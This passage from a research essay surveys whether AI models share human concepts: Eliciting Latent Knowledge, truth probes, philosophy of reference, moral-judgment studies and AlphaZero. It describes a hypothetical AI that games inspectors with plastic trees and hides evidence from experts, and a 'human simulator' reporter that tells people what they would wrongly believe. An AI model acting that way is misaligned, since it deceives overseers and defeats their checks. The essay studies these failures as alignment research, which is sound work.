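Christiano and colleagues consider what the reporter might learn if the predictor and the person each reasoned with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the points that contain the diamond, checks whether they lie inside the vault, and sets the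 person's variable accordingly. It translates the state of the predictor's net into human terms. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Situation | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
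| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A skilled thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | Gone | Still there | Still there |

If the training set contains only situations like the first two, both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same loss. Adding situations like the third gives the human simulator a lower loss, because it predicts the person's wrong label. Suppose a training set has 10,000 labels, ten of them mistakes of this kind, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. The direct translator loses about 6.6 bits on each mistaken label and the human simulator about 0.015, a total difference of about 66 bits. If people removed the ten mistakes, the losses would be equal, and the result would depend on which reporter the training procedure finds more easily.

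### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues tried to find a training method that would always produce the direct translator. In one proposal, a person secretly tampers with the vault and then labels what happened, so the label is right even if an onlooker would miss the trick. Training on these labels rules out a reporter that copies the onlooker's judgment, but not one that reasons with human concepts better than any single person does. If people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, such a reporter could check them all, but it would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

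"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers having people adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best, so that the labellers would know as much as the AI. But the best net might have no variable for "diamond", and people who reasoned with it could then no longer say whether the diamond was there. This is Wentworth's pointers problem again.

Another approach is to prefer simpler reporters. The human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor's concepts move away from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so beyond some point the human simulator would be simpler. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about preferring faster reporters, since the direct translator can reuse the predictor's computations, but they found ways for this to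 fail too.

Gao reports an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that the direct translator should take few bits to specify. A short list of correct answers to yes-or-no questions that nobody can settle today, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would rule out most bad reporters. A reporter that had to guess would get all of 20 such questions right only about once in a million tries. The direct translator could therefore be simple in principle, but we don't have the list.

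Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work on much more capable systems. Their counterexamples therefore show that nobody has a method guaranteed to work, but they are weak evidence about how often a real network would become a human simulator.

### Where this research stands in 2026

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals submitted after the original report. One would reward a reporter for giving different answers about two worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator can't do this, because its answers depend only on the footage. However, a reporter could earn the reward by basing its answers on any hidden difference between the worlds, even one unrelated to the diamond.

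The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then tried to avoid translation altogether. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why the predictor forecasts an image of the diamond, then checking whether that reason applies to each new case. Normally, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a replica between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason, even if every atom of the replica is in the right place. Nobody would need to know which of the predictor's variables stands for "diamond". But the method would require an exact definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations in large networks, and ARC considered finding them difficult and possibly infeasible.

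The work is still in progress. *Returning to ARC*, by the returning executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the group's aim as finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect misalignment. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists the check for normal reasons as an optional part of the plan. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 critique, an ARC employee claims that most of the critique's questions have "much clearer answers" in 2026, though clearer answers are still some way short of a method that works on a large model.

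Other researchers have tested more practical methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality and tells it which kind to expect, in the hope that it will give accurate answers when told to expect an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model learning that "ideal" means "correct" rather than "what a very careful person would accept". *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest persona to review what the model has just done. Most of its measured results come from a single test model, into which Anthropic had deliberately built bad behaviour. That is a fair test of whether a method can reveal what a model conceals, but the researchers already knew what there was to find.

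Truth probes give some evidence about whether models separate what is true from what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed is almost at right angles to the truth probe. This is encouraging, because a model with only the human simulator's concepts would not need to represent the two separately. However, the truth probe was trained on facts that people already know, so it may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether it is true.

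*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model says what the user wants to hear. Of the cases tested, these lies are the closest to human simulation. The probes transferred better in base models than in chat models, so post-training may make this kind of lie harder to detect. Results also depend on which layer the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements in some early layers got the negated versions almost exactly backwards, although the same kind of probe worked in the middle layers.

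### What fixes a word's referent

Philosophers were asking what connects a word to its referent long before language models existed. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that its lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different, complicated chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about "water", but one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head does not determine what their words refer to. He also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could tell the difference.

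W. V. O. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since wherever there is one there are the others. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that would not decide between them, because the linguist must first choose which local phrase means "the same", and a different choice would fit a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that no behavioural evidence could settle the question, and he called this the inscrutability of reference.

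Quine's problem matters less for AI safety than it might seem, because his alternative referents, such as trees and undetached tree parts, always occur together. An AI that set out to protect every undetached tree part would protect the trees, so it makes no practical difference which one its words refer to. The difference between trees and things that look like trees can matter, because the two usually occur together but an AI can make something that looks like a tree and isn't one.

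Putnam later argued that reference is uncertain in a much more radical way. Suppose the world contains only an oak, a pine and a chair. "Tree" applies to the oak and the pine, and "furniture" to the chair. Now reinterpret every word by moving the oak to the chair, the chair to the pine and the pine to the oak. "The oak" now names the chair, "tree" applies to the chair and the oak, and "furniture" applies to the pine. "The oak is a tree" is still true, because the chair is one of the things that "tree" now applies to. In general, for any reshuffling π of the things in the world, let each name n and each predicate F take new referents

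I′(n) = π(I(n)), I′(F) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(F)}.

Every sentence then keeps its truth value, so even a complete list of true sentences doesn't determine what their words refer to. This is the simplest form of Putnam's model-theoretic argument, and a more extreme version of the problem with similarity tables, where swapping the patterns for "chair" and "stool" left the score unchanged.

One might reply that "tree" refers to trees because trees cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that we could reinterpret the word "cause" along with the rest. David Lewis, in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), objected that whatever fixes reference, whether causes or something else, does so even if we can't describe it. He thought that some groupings of things are more natural than others, and so more eligible as referents, and that a word refers to the most eligible grouping that fits how people use it. The grouping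 of chair and oak is unnatural, so on this view "tree" doesn't refer to it.

Lewis's answer resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, since both rely on the world having real divisions. It also plausibly explains why the English word "tree" excludes convincing fakes, even though people sometimes call them trees. "Trees, plus whatever would fool us" is a much less natural grouping than "trees". But fit with use matters too. If a model uses an internal variable mainly to predict what people will call a tree, and the variable is active for every fake that would fool them, then "what people would call a tree" fits that use better than "trees" does.

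### Whether a model's words refer

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, maps the positions that philosophers and computer scientists have taken on this question. He distinguishes inferential meaning, which is how expressions relate to one another, from reference, which is how they relate to the world. The map has four yes-or-no questions:

- Do models have inferential meaning?
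- Do they refer because of the structure inside them?
- Do they refer because of outside causes, such as their training data?
- Do only chatbots refer, because people have given them feedback?

Four such questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, or 12 if we exclude those with a yes to both of the last two, since those two answers arguably contradict each other. Søgaard finds that people have argued for only five combinations.

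Piantadosi and Hill (2022) hold that models have inferential meaning without reference. On this view, the meaning of an expression is its conceptual role, or how it relates to other expressions. Someone who knows that an oak is a tree, that trees grow from seeds and that people fell them for timber knows much of what "oak" means. Piantadosi and Hill point out that many words are meaningful to us but have no discernible referent.

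Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) and others hold that models refer because they belong to the right causal chains. For example, a child gets a name at birth, other people pick it up, and it still refers to that child when strangers use it. A model gets its words from people who were already using them to refer, so the word "elm" in its output could refer to elms just as it did for Putnam. Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), think training on human feedback can enable a model to refer. Søgaard reads them as saying that, among language models, only chatbots can refer.

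Søgaard rejects the restriction to chatbots with a thought experiment. If a base model were already so good at conversation that feedback changed none of its parameters, the chatbot and the base model would be identical, yet the restriction implies that only the chatbot refers. He also finds the causal account too permissive, since it would count a badly trained model as referring even if the model had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops.

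Søgaard argues that structure inside the model also helps determine what its words refer to. Computer scientists have built bilingual dictionaries by aligning the representations of two languages without any translated examples, and he doubts that this would work if the models had learned only how words relate to each other. He thinks Putnam's reshuffling does not work here, because the distances between a model's representations are fixed and the model uses them to draw inferences. Swapping the oak and the chair would change those distances. He therefore proposes a sixth position, in which models have inferential meaning and refer through both internal structure and outside causes. For example, internal structure may fix what colour words refer to, and causal chains may fix what names refer to.

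Søgaard's reply to the reshuffling argument is convincing, but it doesn't solve the problem of the fake tree, because a perfect fake would have the same place among the model's representations as a real tree. Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, which relates words to some representation of the world, from strong reference, which relates them to the world itself, and claims evidence only for weak reference. Researchers have aligned language models with photographs and brain recordings, but these are also representations, and a good fake could produce the same ones as a real tree.

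### Whether reference settles what an AI would do

Even if models refer to real trees through causal chains, we can't infer that they would protect real trees. Søgaard's two identical models would behave the same way, whichever one refers. The person on Earth and the double on Twin Earth would both drink whatever was in the glass. If two systems can behave alike while their words refer to different things, the difference in reference can't explain what either of them does.

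What an AI brings about depends on the concept its plans use, which may differ from what its words refer to. Suppose an AI promises to keep a hillside wooded. Its word "tree" refers to trees, because it learned the word from us. But if its plans aim at "what inspectors will call a tree", it may put up plastic ones if they are cheaper and good enough to pass. We could fairly say that it had broken its promise, since the word meant trees, but the shared meaning would not have prevented the outcome. An AI that optimises hard is more likely to do this, because it searches through many more plans and can find the rare ones in which inspectors would call something a tree when it isn't one.

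One part of the causal picture does affect behaviour. People who rely on experts change their minds when the experts correct them, as Putnam presumably would if a botanist told him that his elm was a beech. Søgaard reports that, for the philosopher Patrick Butlin, a chatbot shares our concept of a tree only if it is disposed to stop counting something as a tree once it learns that experts don't. An AI with that disposition would take down its plastic trees when someone pointed them out, and it might look for the truth itself if it understood that the experts wanted it to. But the disposition wouldn't correct mistakes that no expert notices, and if the AI controls what the experts see, it could keep their approval by hiding the evidence.

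### Defining a concept and applying it

A model may misapply a word even in cases that people can easily check. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied models that define a concept correctly and then fail to use it. They named this failure after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real villages. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define haikus incorrectly and write them incorrectly too. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

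The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they made mistakes with a concept after defining it correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an example fits the concept | 28% (guessing gives 50%) | 24% | 33% |
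| Writing an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing an example so that it fits or doesn't | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report the first row on a doubled scale, where guessing scores 1 and the models score 0.55. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, filled in a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

The study didn't test people on the same tasks. It assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, which is doubtful for some of these concepts. Many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a clumsy line. In some tasks, models had to find psychological biases in Reddit posts, where even the experts who supplied the answers might disagree. Rhymes and syllables are also unusually hard for a system that reads text as tokens rather than sounds. The seven models date from 2024 and early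 2025, so the failure rates may well be lower in today's systems.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether each model applied concepts consistently. A model wrote either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate conversation. Across nine models, the classification conflicted with what the model had set out to write about 11% of the time, with GPT-4o at 32% and DeepSeek-R1 at 2%. A model that often contradicts itself may not have a single concept behind the word. Similarly, a model might judge a moral scenario differently after someone rewords it.

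DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with itself, yet it misclassified examples about 24% of the time and tied for the most mistakes in editing. It may have a stable concept with a slightly different boundary from ours, or it may have written easy examples for itself while the researchers' examples were harder. Having it classify the same difficult examples twice, in different words, would help to separate these explanations, since a stable concept should produce the same mistakes both times. Developers can correct such mistakes, whatever their cause, because people can recognise and label them, but they can't correct mistakes about a fake that fools everyone.

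## Moral concepts and human moral judgment

A botanist can test whether a plant is a real tree, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an act is wrong. Researchers therefore mostly assess whether a model shares our moral concepts by comparing its verdicts with those of a group of people. Models do very well on this comparison, but less well when researchers change the wording of a case or ask for the reasons behind a verdict.

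### Correlations with average ratings

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral judgments with people's on 464 short scenarios from five psychology papers, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space, or saving someone from being hit by a car. After seeing 16 rated examples, GPT-3.5 rated how moral each act was, and its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. The correlation stayed above 0.93 across the age groups and genders they checked. They also ran tests to check that the model had not simply memorised the scenarios.

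Dillion and colleagues had doubted that a language model could predict people's moral judgments, and they called the result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage, or had a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5's judgments differed from people's where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

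A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's even if the model exaggerates every rating. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study by Matthew Grizzard in which 940 people rated 60 situations. The predictions of two ChatGPT models correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

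The correlation also depends on which scenarios are used. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reused 30 of the 464 scenarios, with a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each had an average human rating at least 1.96 points from zero. A rater who gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would correlate with those averages at 0.99, and none of the four models in the study scored higher. On such a list, a high correlation shows only that a model can tell good acts from bad ones. The full set of 464 included milder cases, so the original 0.95 probably shows somewhat more.

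### Changing a few letters

Schröder and colleagues wanted to know whether the models were responding to what the scenarios meant or to how they were worded. They rewrote each of the 30 so that most of the words stayed the same but the meaning changed. Then 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions, with a warning that odd words were not errors. The models received the same warning. These are some of the average ratings:

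| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Running in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
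| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | ... looking for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | ... to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating to shaving the elder as to shaming him. Across all 30 items, its ratings changed by 0.42 points on average, compared with 2.20 for people. The other models were GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

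| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between the rater's own two sets | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |

People's ratings of the reworded items correlate at 0.54 with their ratings of the originals. A model that ignored the rewording and repeated people's original ratings would therefore score 0.54, and the two GPT models did no better than that. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, but their ratings still changed differently from people's. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the drop. About 187 people rated each version, and the spread of their answers implies that the averages of two such groups would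 correlate at about 0.98.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text that looks similar rather than to text with a similar meaning. The results for the two GPT models fit this well. GPT-4o-mini rated running in a marathon in order to win, which is an ordinary thing to do, as badly as cheating. One could object to other examples, since "shave" looks like a misprint for "shame" and some of the new scenarios are absurd, such as shutting an elevator door on an elderly mosquito.

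This failure looks more like misreading than like a different moral concept. A model that rates shaving an elder at −3.82 probably missed that the sentence is about a shave, and it might well call a shave harmless if asked directly. The distinction matters less in practice, since a system that acts on a misreading does the wrong thing whatever its concepts are. The models tested are also old. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a 2026 model, and Schröder and colleagues note that similar failures with negation have become less frequent in larger models. Their result is therefore better evidence of how little a correlation of 0.99 can prove than of what current systems get wrong.

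### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and collected reasons as well as verdicts. It took 500 items from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions, with 100 each on commonsense morality, duties, justice, overall welfare and character. Three people and seven models judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority verdict on 88–89% of the items.

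Any two of the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. If annotators are interchangeable, a fourth would match the majority of the other three on between 88% and 93% of items, so the leading models are about as close to the majority as another annotator would be.

For some kinds of item, the annotators and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list. Machidon and colleagues measured how far two lists of chosen moral principles, A and B, overlap with the Jaccard index:

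J(A,B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of principles on both lists divided by the number on either. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and promise-keeping, the index is 1/3. Where the form allowed only one choice, they counted how often two raters made the same one.

| Reasons for | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense verdicts (principles) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
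| Duty verdicts (principles) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Duty verdicts (status of the excuse) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice verdicts | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The paper emphasises how low the middle column is, but people hardly agree with one another about reasons either. In each row, the models' overlap with people is between 83% and 89% of the overlap among people, even though the middle column includes weaker open models. By this measure, the reasons models give are only a little less typical than a random annotator's. The frontier models agree with one another about principles far more than people do, as they also did when listing the properties of abstract words.

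The stronger evidence is that the models' choices differ from people's in a consistent direction. In the items about duties, someone gives an excuse for not doing something, and the rater judges whether the excuse is reasonable and why. In one item, a person asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and another answers that he stole the car. All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all such items, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When people gave a principle for these verdicts, they most often chose keeping promises, which the models chose much less often.

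Part of this tendency may come from the form, which let raters choose only one answer. Stealing a car is both morally wrong and irrelevant to the toll, so raters had to guess which answer the researchers wanted. But the tendency matters if it is real. The duty to keep a promise depends on what two people said earlier and on whether one of them relied on it, and neither has to involve visible harm. A model that objects to broken promises only because they are disrespectful might be willing to break one if it could do so politely. In another case, the verdicts themselves differed. A seller says he deserves good publicity from a customer for selling him a nice truck. The annotators found this reasonable, but the frontier models did not, perhaps because nobody had agreed to it.

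The five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so their majority verdict is specific to that background. Machidon and colleagues also point out that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. Because the same is true of people, the study compares the justifications that models and people give.

Smaller studies point in the same direction. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that five models broadly reproduced some of people's overall patterns of judgment about acts of disclosure, but described the motives behind disclosure as kinder and less hostile than people did. In four of the five, seeing a motive as competitive also affected the model's rating of the person's character less than it affected people's ratings. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) suggests that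 models give more weight than people do to reasons written down as rules, and less to emotional cues that a situation only implies, but it compared the models with just 20 people.

### What is right and what people would do

A model may predict how people behave without deciding as they do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models read about someone who witnesses a crime. The researchers varied how serious the crime was and whether the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. They then asked either whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would.

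When asked what is right, the models nearly always favoured reporting the culprit, even a friend or relative. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and much less often when the culprit was close to them. They also mentioned loyalty much more when explaining these predictions. When making their own decisions, they followed what they had called right and reported the culprit more than 90% of the time on average. The models had therefore learned that loyalty affects what people do, but loyalty had little effect on their own choices.

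We can't conclude that the models have an inhuman concept of loyalty, because many people would also say that reporting a violent brother is right and then not do it. The researchers didn't ask people what is right or what they would do, so we don't know whether people would show the same gap. If they would, the models are close to the values people profess but far from how people behave. An AI meant to act on human values would need to know whether that means the values people profess or the ones they act on. The researchers also found signs that post-training can affect the gap between what models say people should do and what they say people would do.

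To check the models' predictions about people, the researchers had four annotators decide whether each of 80 cases should be reported and tick the moral values involved. The predictions had a rank correlation above 0.90 with these decisions. For each value, the researchers also compared its share of the moral words in a model's explanation with its share of the annotators' ticks. The two shares correlated at about 0.7 for loyalty but about −0.54 for care, so the models tended to use more words about care in cases where the annotators ticked it less often.

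The negative figure is hard to interpret. The models' explanations contained only about five moral words each, and the researchers used a dictionary to assign each word to a value. Because they converted both sets of values to shares, a model that wrote more about loyalty scored lower on care, even if it expressed just as much concern for the victim. The annotators were members of the research team, and they agreed less with one another about values than about decisions. Showing that models and people disagree about care would take a larger test in which people write their own explanations.

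### Forced choices and unstable answers

In the Moral Machine dilemmas, a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and the answers reveal preferences such as saving more people rather than fewer, or the young rather than the old. Takemoto (2024) gave these dilemmas to language models and found that the models broadly shared people's preferences but were more uncompromising. If people save the larger group in 75% of comparisons and a model always does, the model matches the majority every time but doesn't reflect the quarter of answers that went the other way. Such a model matches a population poorly, but it could still match one person, who may also answer such questions the same way every time. Dillion and colleagues make the related point that a language model can stand in for only one participant.

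Jin and colleagues (2025) put dilemmas of this kind to models in more than 100 languages and found that the models matched people better in some languages than in others. This could mean that a model has no stable set of moral concepts, or only that it switches between communities' concepts as the language changes.

Some of the instability has nothing to do with morality. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report that models show amplified versions of the cognitive biases people have in moral decisions. An amplified human bias could mean that a model learned the bias from people and exaggerated it, but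 a preference for a certain label reflects the test format rather than the model's concept of harm. Researchers can average over labels and orders before they look for moral differences. Without this balancing, a forced choice is weak evidence for either side.

### Whether models judge theft and bad manners alike

These studies all look at models' answers. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) instead looks inside 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It examines whether the parts of a model that produce a moral verdict respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct against a norm, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt.

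The researchers wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, one better than the other. One moral pair contrasted comforting a crying child at the playground with mocking the child. Other pairs differed by a nonmoral standard, such as etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party) or prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip). A third kind described how good a thing was, rather than anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the purpose of the pairs rated them, and 227 pairs passed. Each phrase appeared both with "is morally" after it and with only "is" after it.

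A transformer's attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier words. For each pair, the researchers ran the model on the worse version while copying in the output of one head from the better version, and recorded how far the answer moved. Call this effect e_ih for pair i and head h. Comparing raw effects would mislead, because in one model 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral ones. They therefore calculated each head's share of the total:

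share_ih = |e_ih| / Σ_h′ |e_ih′|.

If every head has twice the effect on one pair as on another, the shares stay the same. In each model, the researchers took the ten heads that had looked most moral on an earlier set of pairs and divided these heads' average share on the new moral pairs by their average share on the pairs about other norms. A ratio well above 1 would have meant the heads specialise in morality. It was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

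The models rely on these heads. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing the heads' output reduced the difference between the model's answers to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. But the original heads seem to be part of a general evaluation system that also responds when something good or bad merely happens to a person.

Features found with sparse autoencoders were even less specific. In one small model, the features that had seemed moral had an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When the researchers added "morally" to the end of the neutral prompts, the average rose to 0.096. When they replaced "morally" with "typically" in the moral prompts, it fell to 0.007. The features mostly detect the word "morally", but someone naming them from the prompts that activate them would have called them moral concepts.

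The models can still tell the standards apart, and they use the moral category a little when judging moral pairs. When prompted to say what a phrase was "a matter of", each model gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen in 81–92% of cases. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction for the moral category, or replacing it with another standard's direction, weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2–11%. The same change weakened other judgments less or not at all.

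The same may be true of people. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or apply a general capacity for judging conduct, and the second view fits what Liga and colleagues found in models. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems have, and the phrases were short. A harder test could check whether models treat moral rules as independent of authority, which developmental psychologists consider characteristic of morality. Avoiding the host stops being rude if the host has asked to be left alone, but a teacher's permission doesn't make it acceptable to mock a crying child. If a model's verdict changed in the first case but not the second, it would be treating morality as more than strong disapproval.

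### What a matching verdict is evidence for

We can distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator only in cases where they answer differently, and the same is true of rival explanations for a moral verdict. Suppose one model condemns acts for reasons people would recognise, and another condemns descriptions that resemble ones people have condemned. Both would match people's verdicts on most familiar cases, so hundreds of such matches barely favour either explanation. The beard scenario is more useful because the two models would probably answer it differently. If the first would give people's answer 90% of the time and the second 10%, one answer that matches people's multiplies the odds in favour of the first by nine. Thirty items like this can therefore provide more evidence than 464 ordinary ones.

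Models that disagree on moral questions may still share the same moral concepts. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that leading models differ widely on ethical dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a moral rule such as honesty, whereas Grok 4.2 often carried out requests that other models refused. The models probably learned what a lie is from similar text, but they seem to differ in how much weight they give to honesty, which their developers influence after pretraining. Two people who share the concept of a lie can likewise disagree about white lies.

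Verdicts collected at one time also don't show how people change their minds, which matters for "wrong" as it does for "tree". Many people would reconsider boiling lobsters alive if they learned that lobsters feel pain. Researchers could test whether a model revises its judgments as people do by adding one fact to a case and checking whether the model's rating moves in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount. The added fact might be that the elder had asked for the shave, or that the trapped rats were someone's pets.

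## Whether concepts stay human-like beyond human ability

Most comparisons so far have tested models on things people can judge, and few of the models judged them better than people do. The AI systems that worry safety researchers most would know more than anyone about at least some subjects, and might think about those subjects in different terms from ours. Researchers disagree about what would then happen to the concepts models share with us today.

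### Three forecasts

The mildest forecast is that an AI system keeps our concepts and adds others. Wentworth comes close to this view. A summary such as "tree" stays useful to anyone who can't track every molecule, however much else they know, just as people kept using "red" after they discovered infrared. If he is right, researchers should be able to find human concepts in a system at every stage of its progress, along with a growing number that people lack. The natural latents theorem gives this forecast only limited support, because it doesn't cover subjects that an AI predicts better than we do.

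In *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Gao expects models' concepts to differ more from ours as models become more capable, especially once they surpass us. Most of a superhuman model's circuits might make its best predictions about the world using concepts alien to us, while a smaller set might keep human-like concepts only to predict people. Gao adds that the model may not need even this smaller set if its main circuits become good enough at predicting people too. Human concepts would then fade from the parts of the system that decide what to do.

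The third forecast is that the world pushes all capable learners towards the same concepts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, holds a moderate version, in which the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so even aliens would notice trees if they paid attention. He accepts that nobody can rule out alien concepts in theory, but sees no theoretical reason to expect them. If a much better concept than ours exists, we probably lack it because we have too little data, computing power or reasoning skill, and an AI with similar limits would miss it too. That argument weakens as AI systems get more of all three, and Shah expects sufficiently intelligent systems to eventually find better concepts that are alien to us.

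Shah's version seems to assume that an AI passes through something like our concepts on its way from below human ability to above it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that no single scale ranks all minds, because there are many goals and environments and no principled way to weigh them against each other. A system could equal people overall with a very different pattern of strengths, and might combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Their argument is about abilities, and two systems with the same ability may or may not share concepts. But it implies that an AI doesn't pass human ability at a single moment. A system may overtake us at programming long before it understands a family quarrel as well as we do, so any drift in its concepts would probably come one subject at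 a time.

### Chess without human games

Chess programs passed human ability decades ago. DeepMind's AlphaZero is especially useful here because it learned only by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network. Some were scores that programmers had written for an older chess engine, Stockfish, such as those for material, king safety and threats. McGrath's team wrote another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes on positions from human games, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

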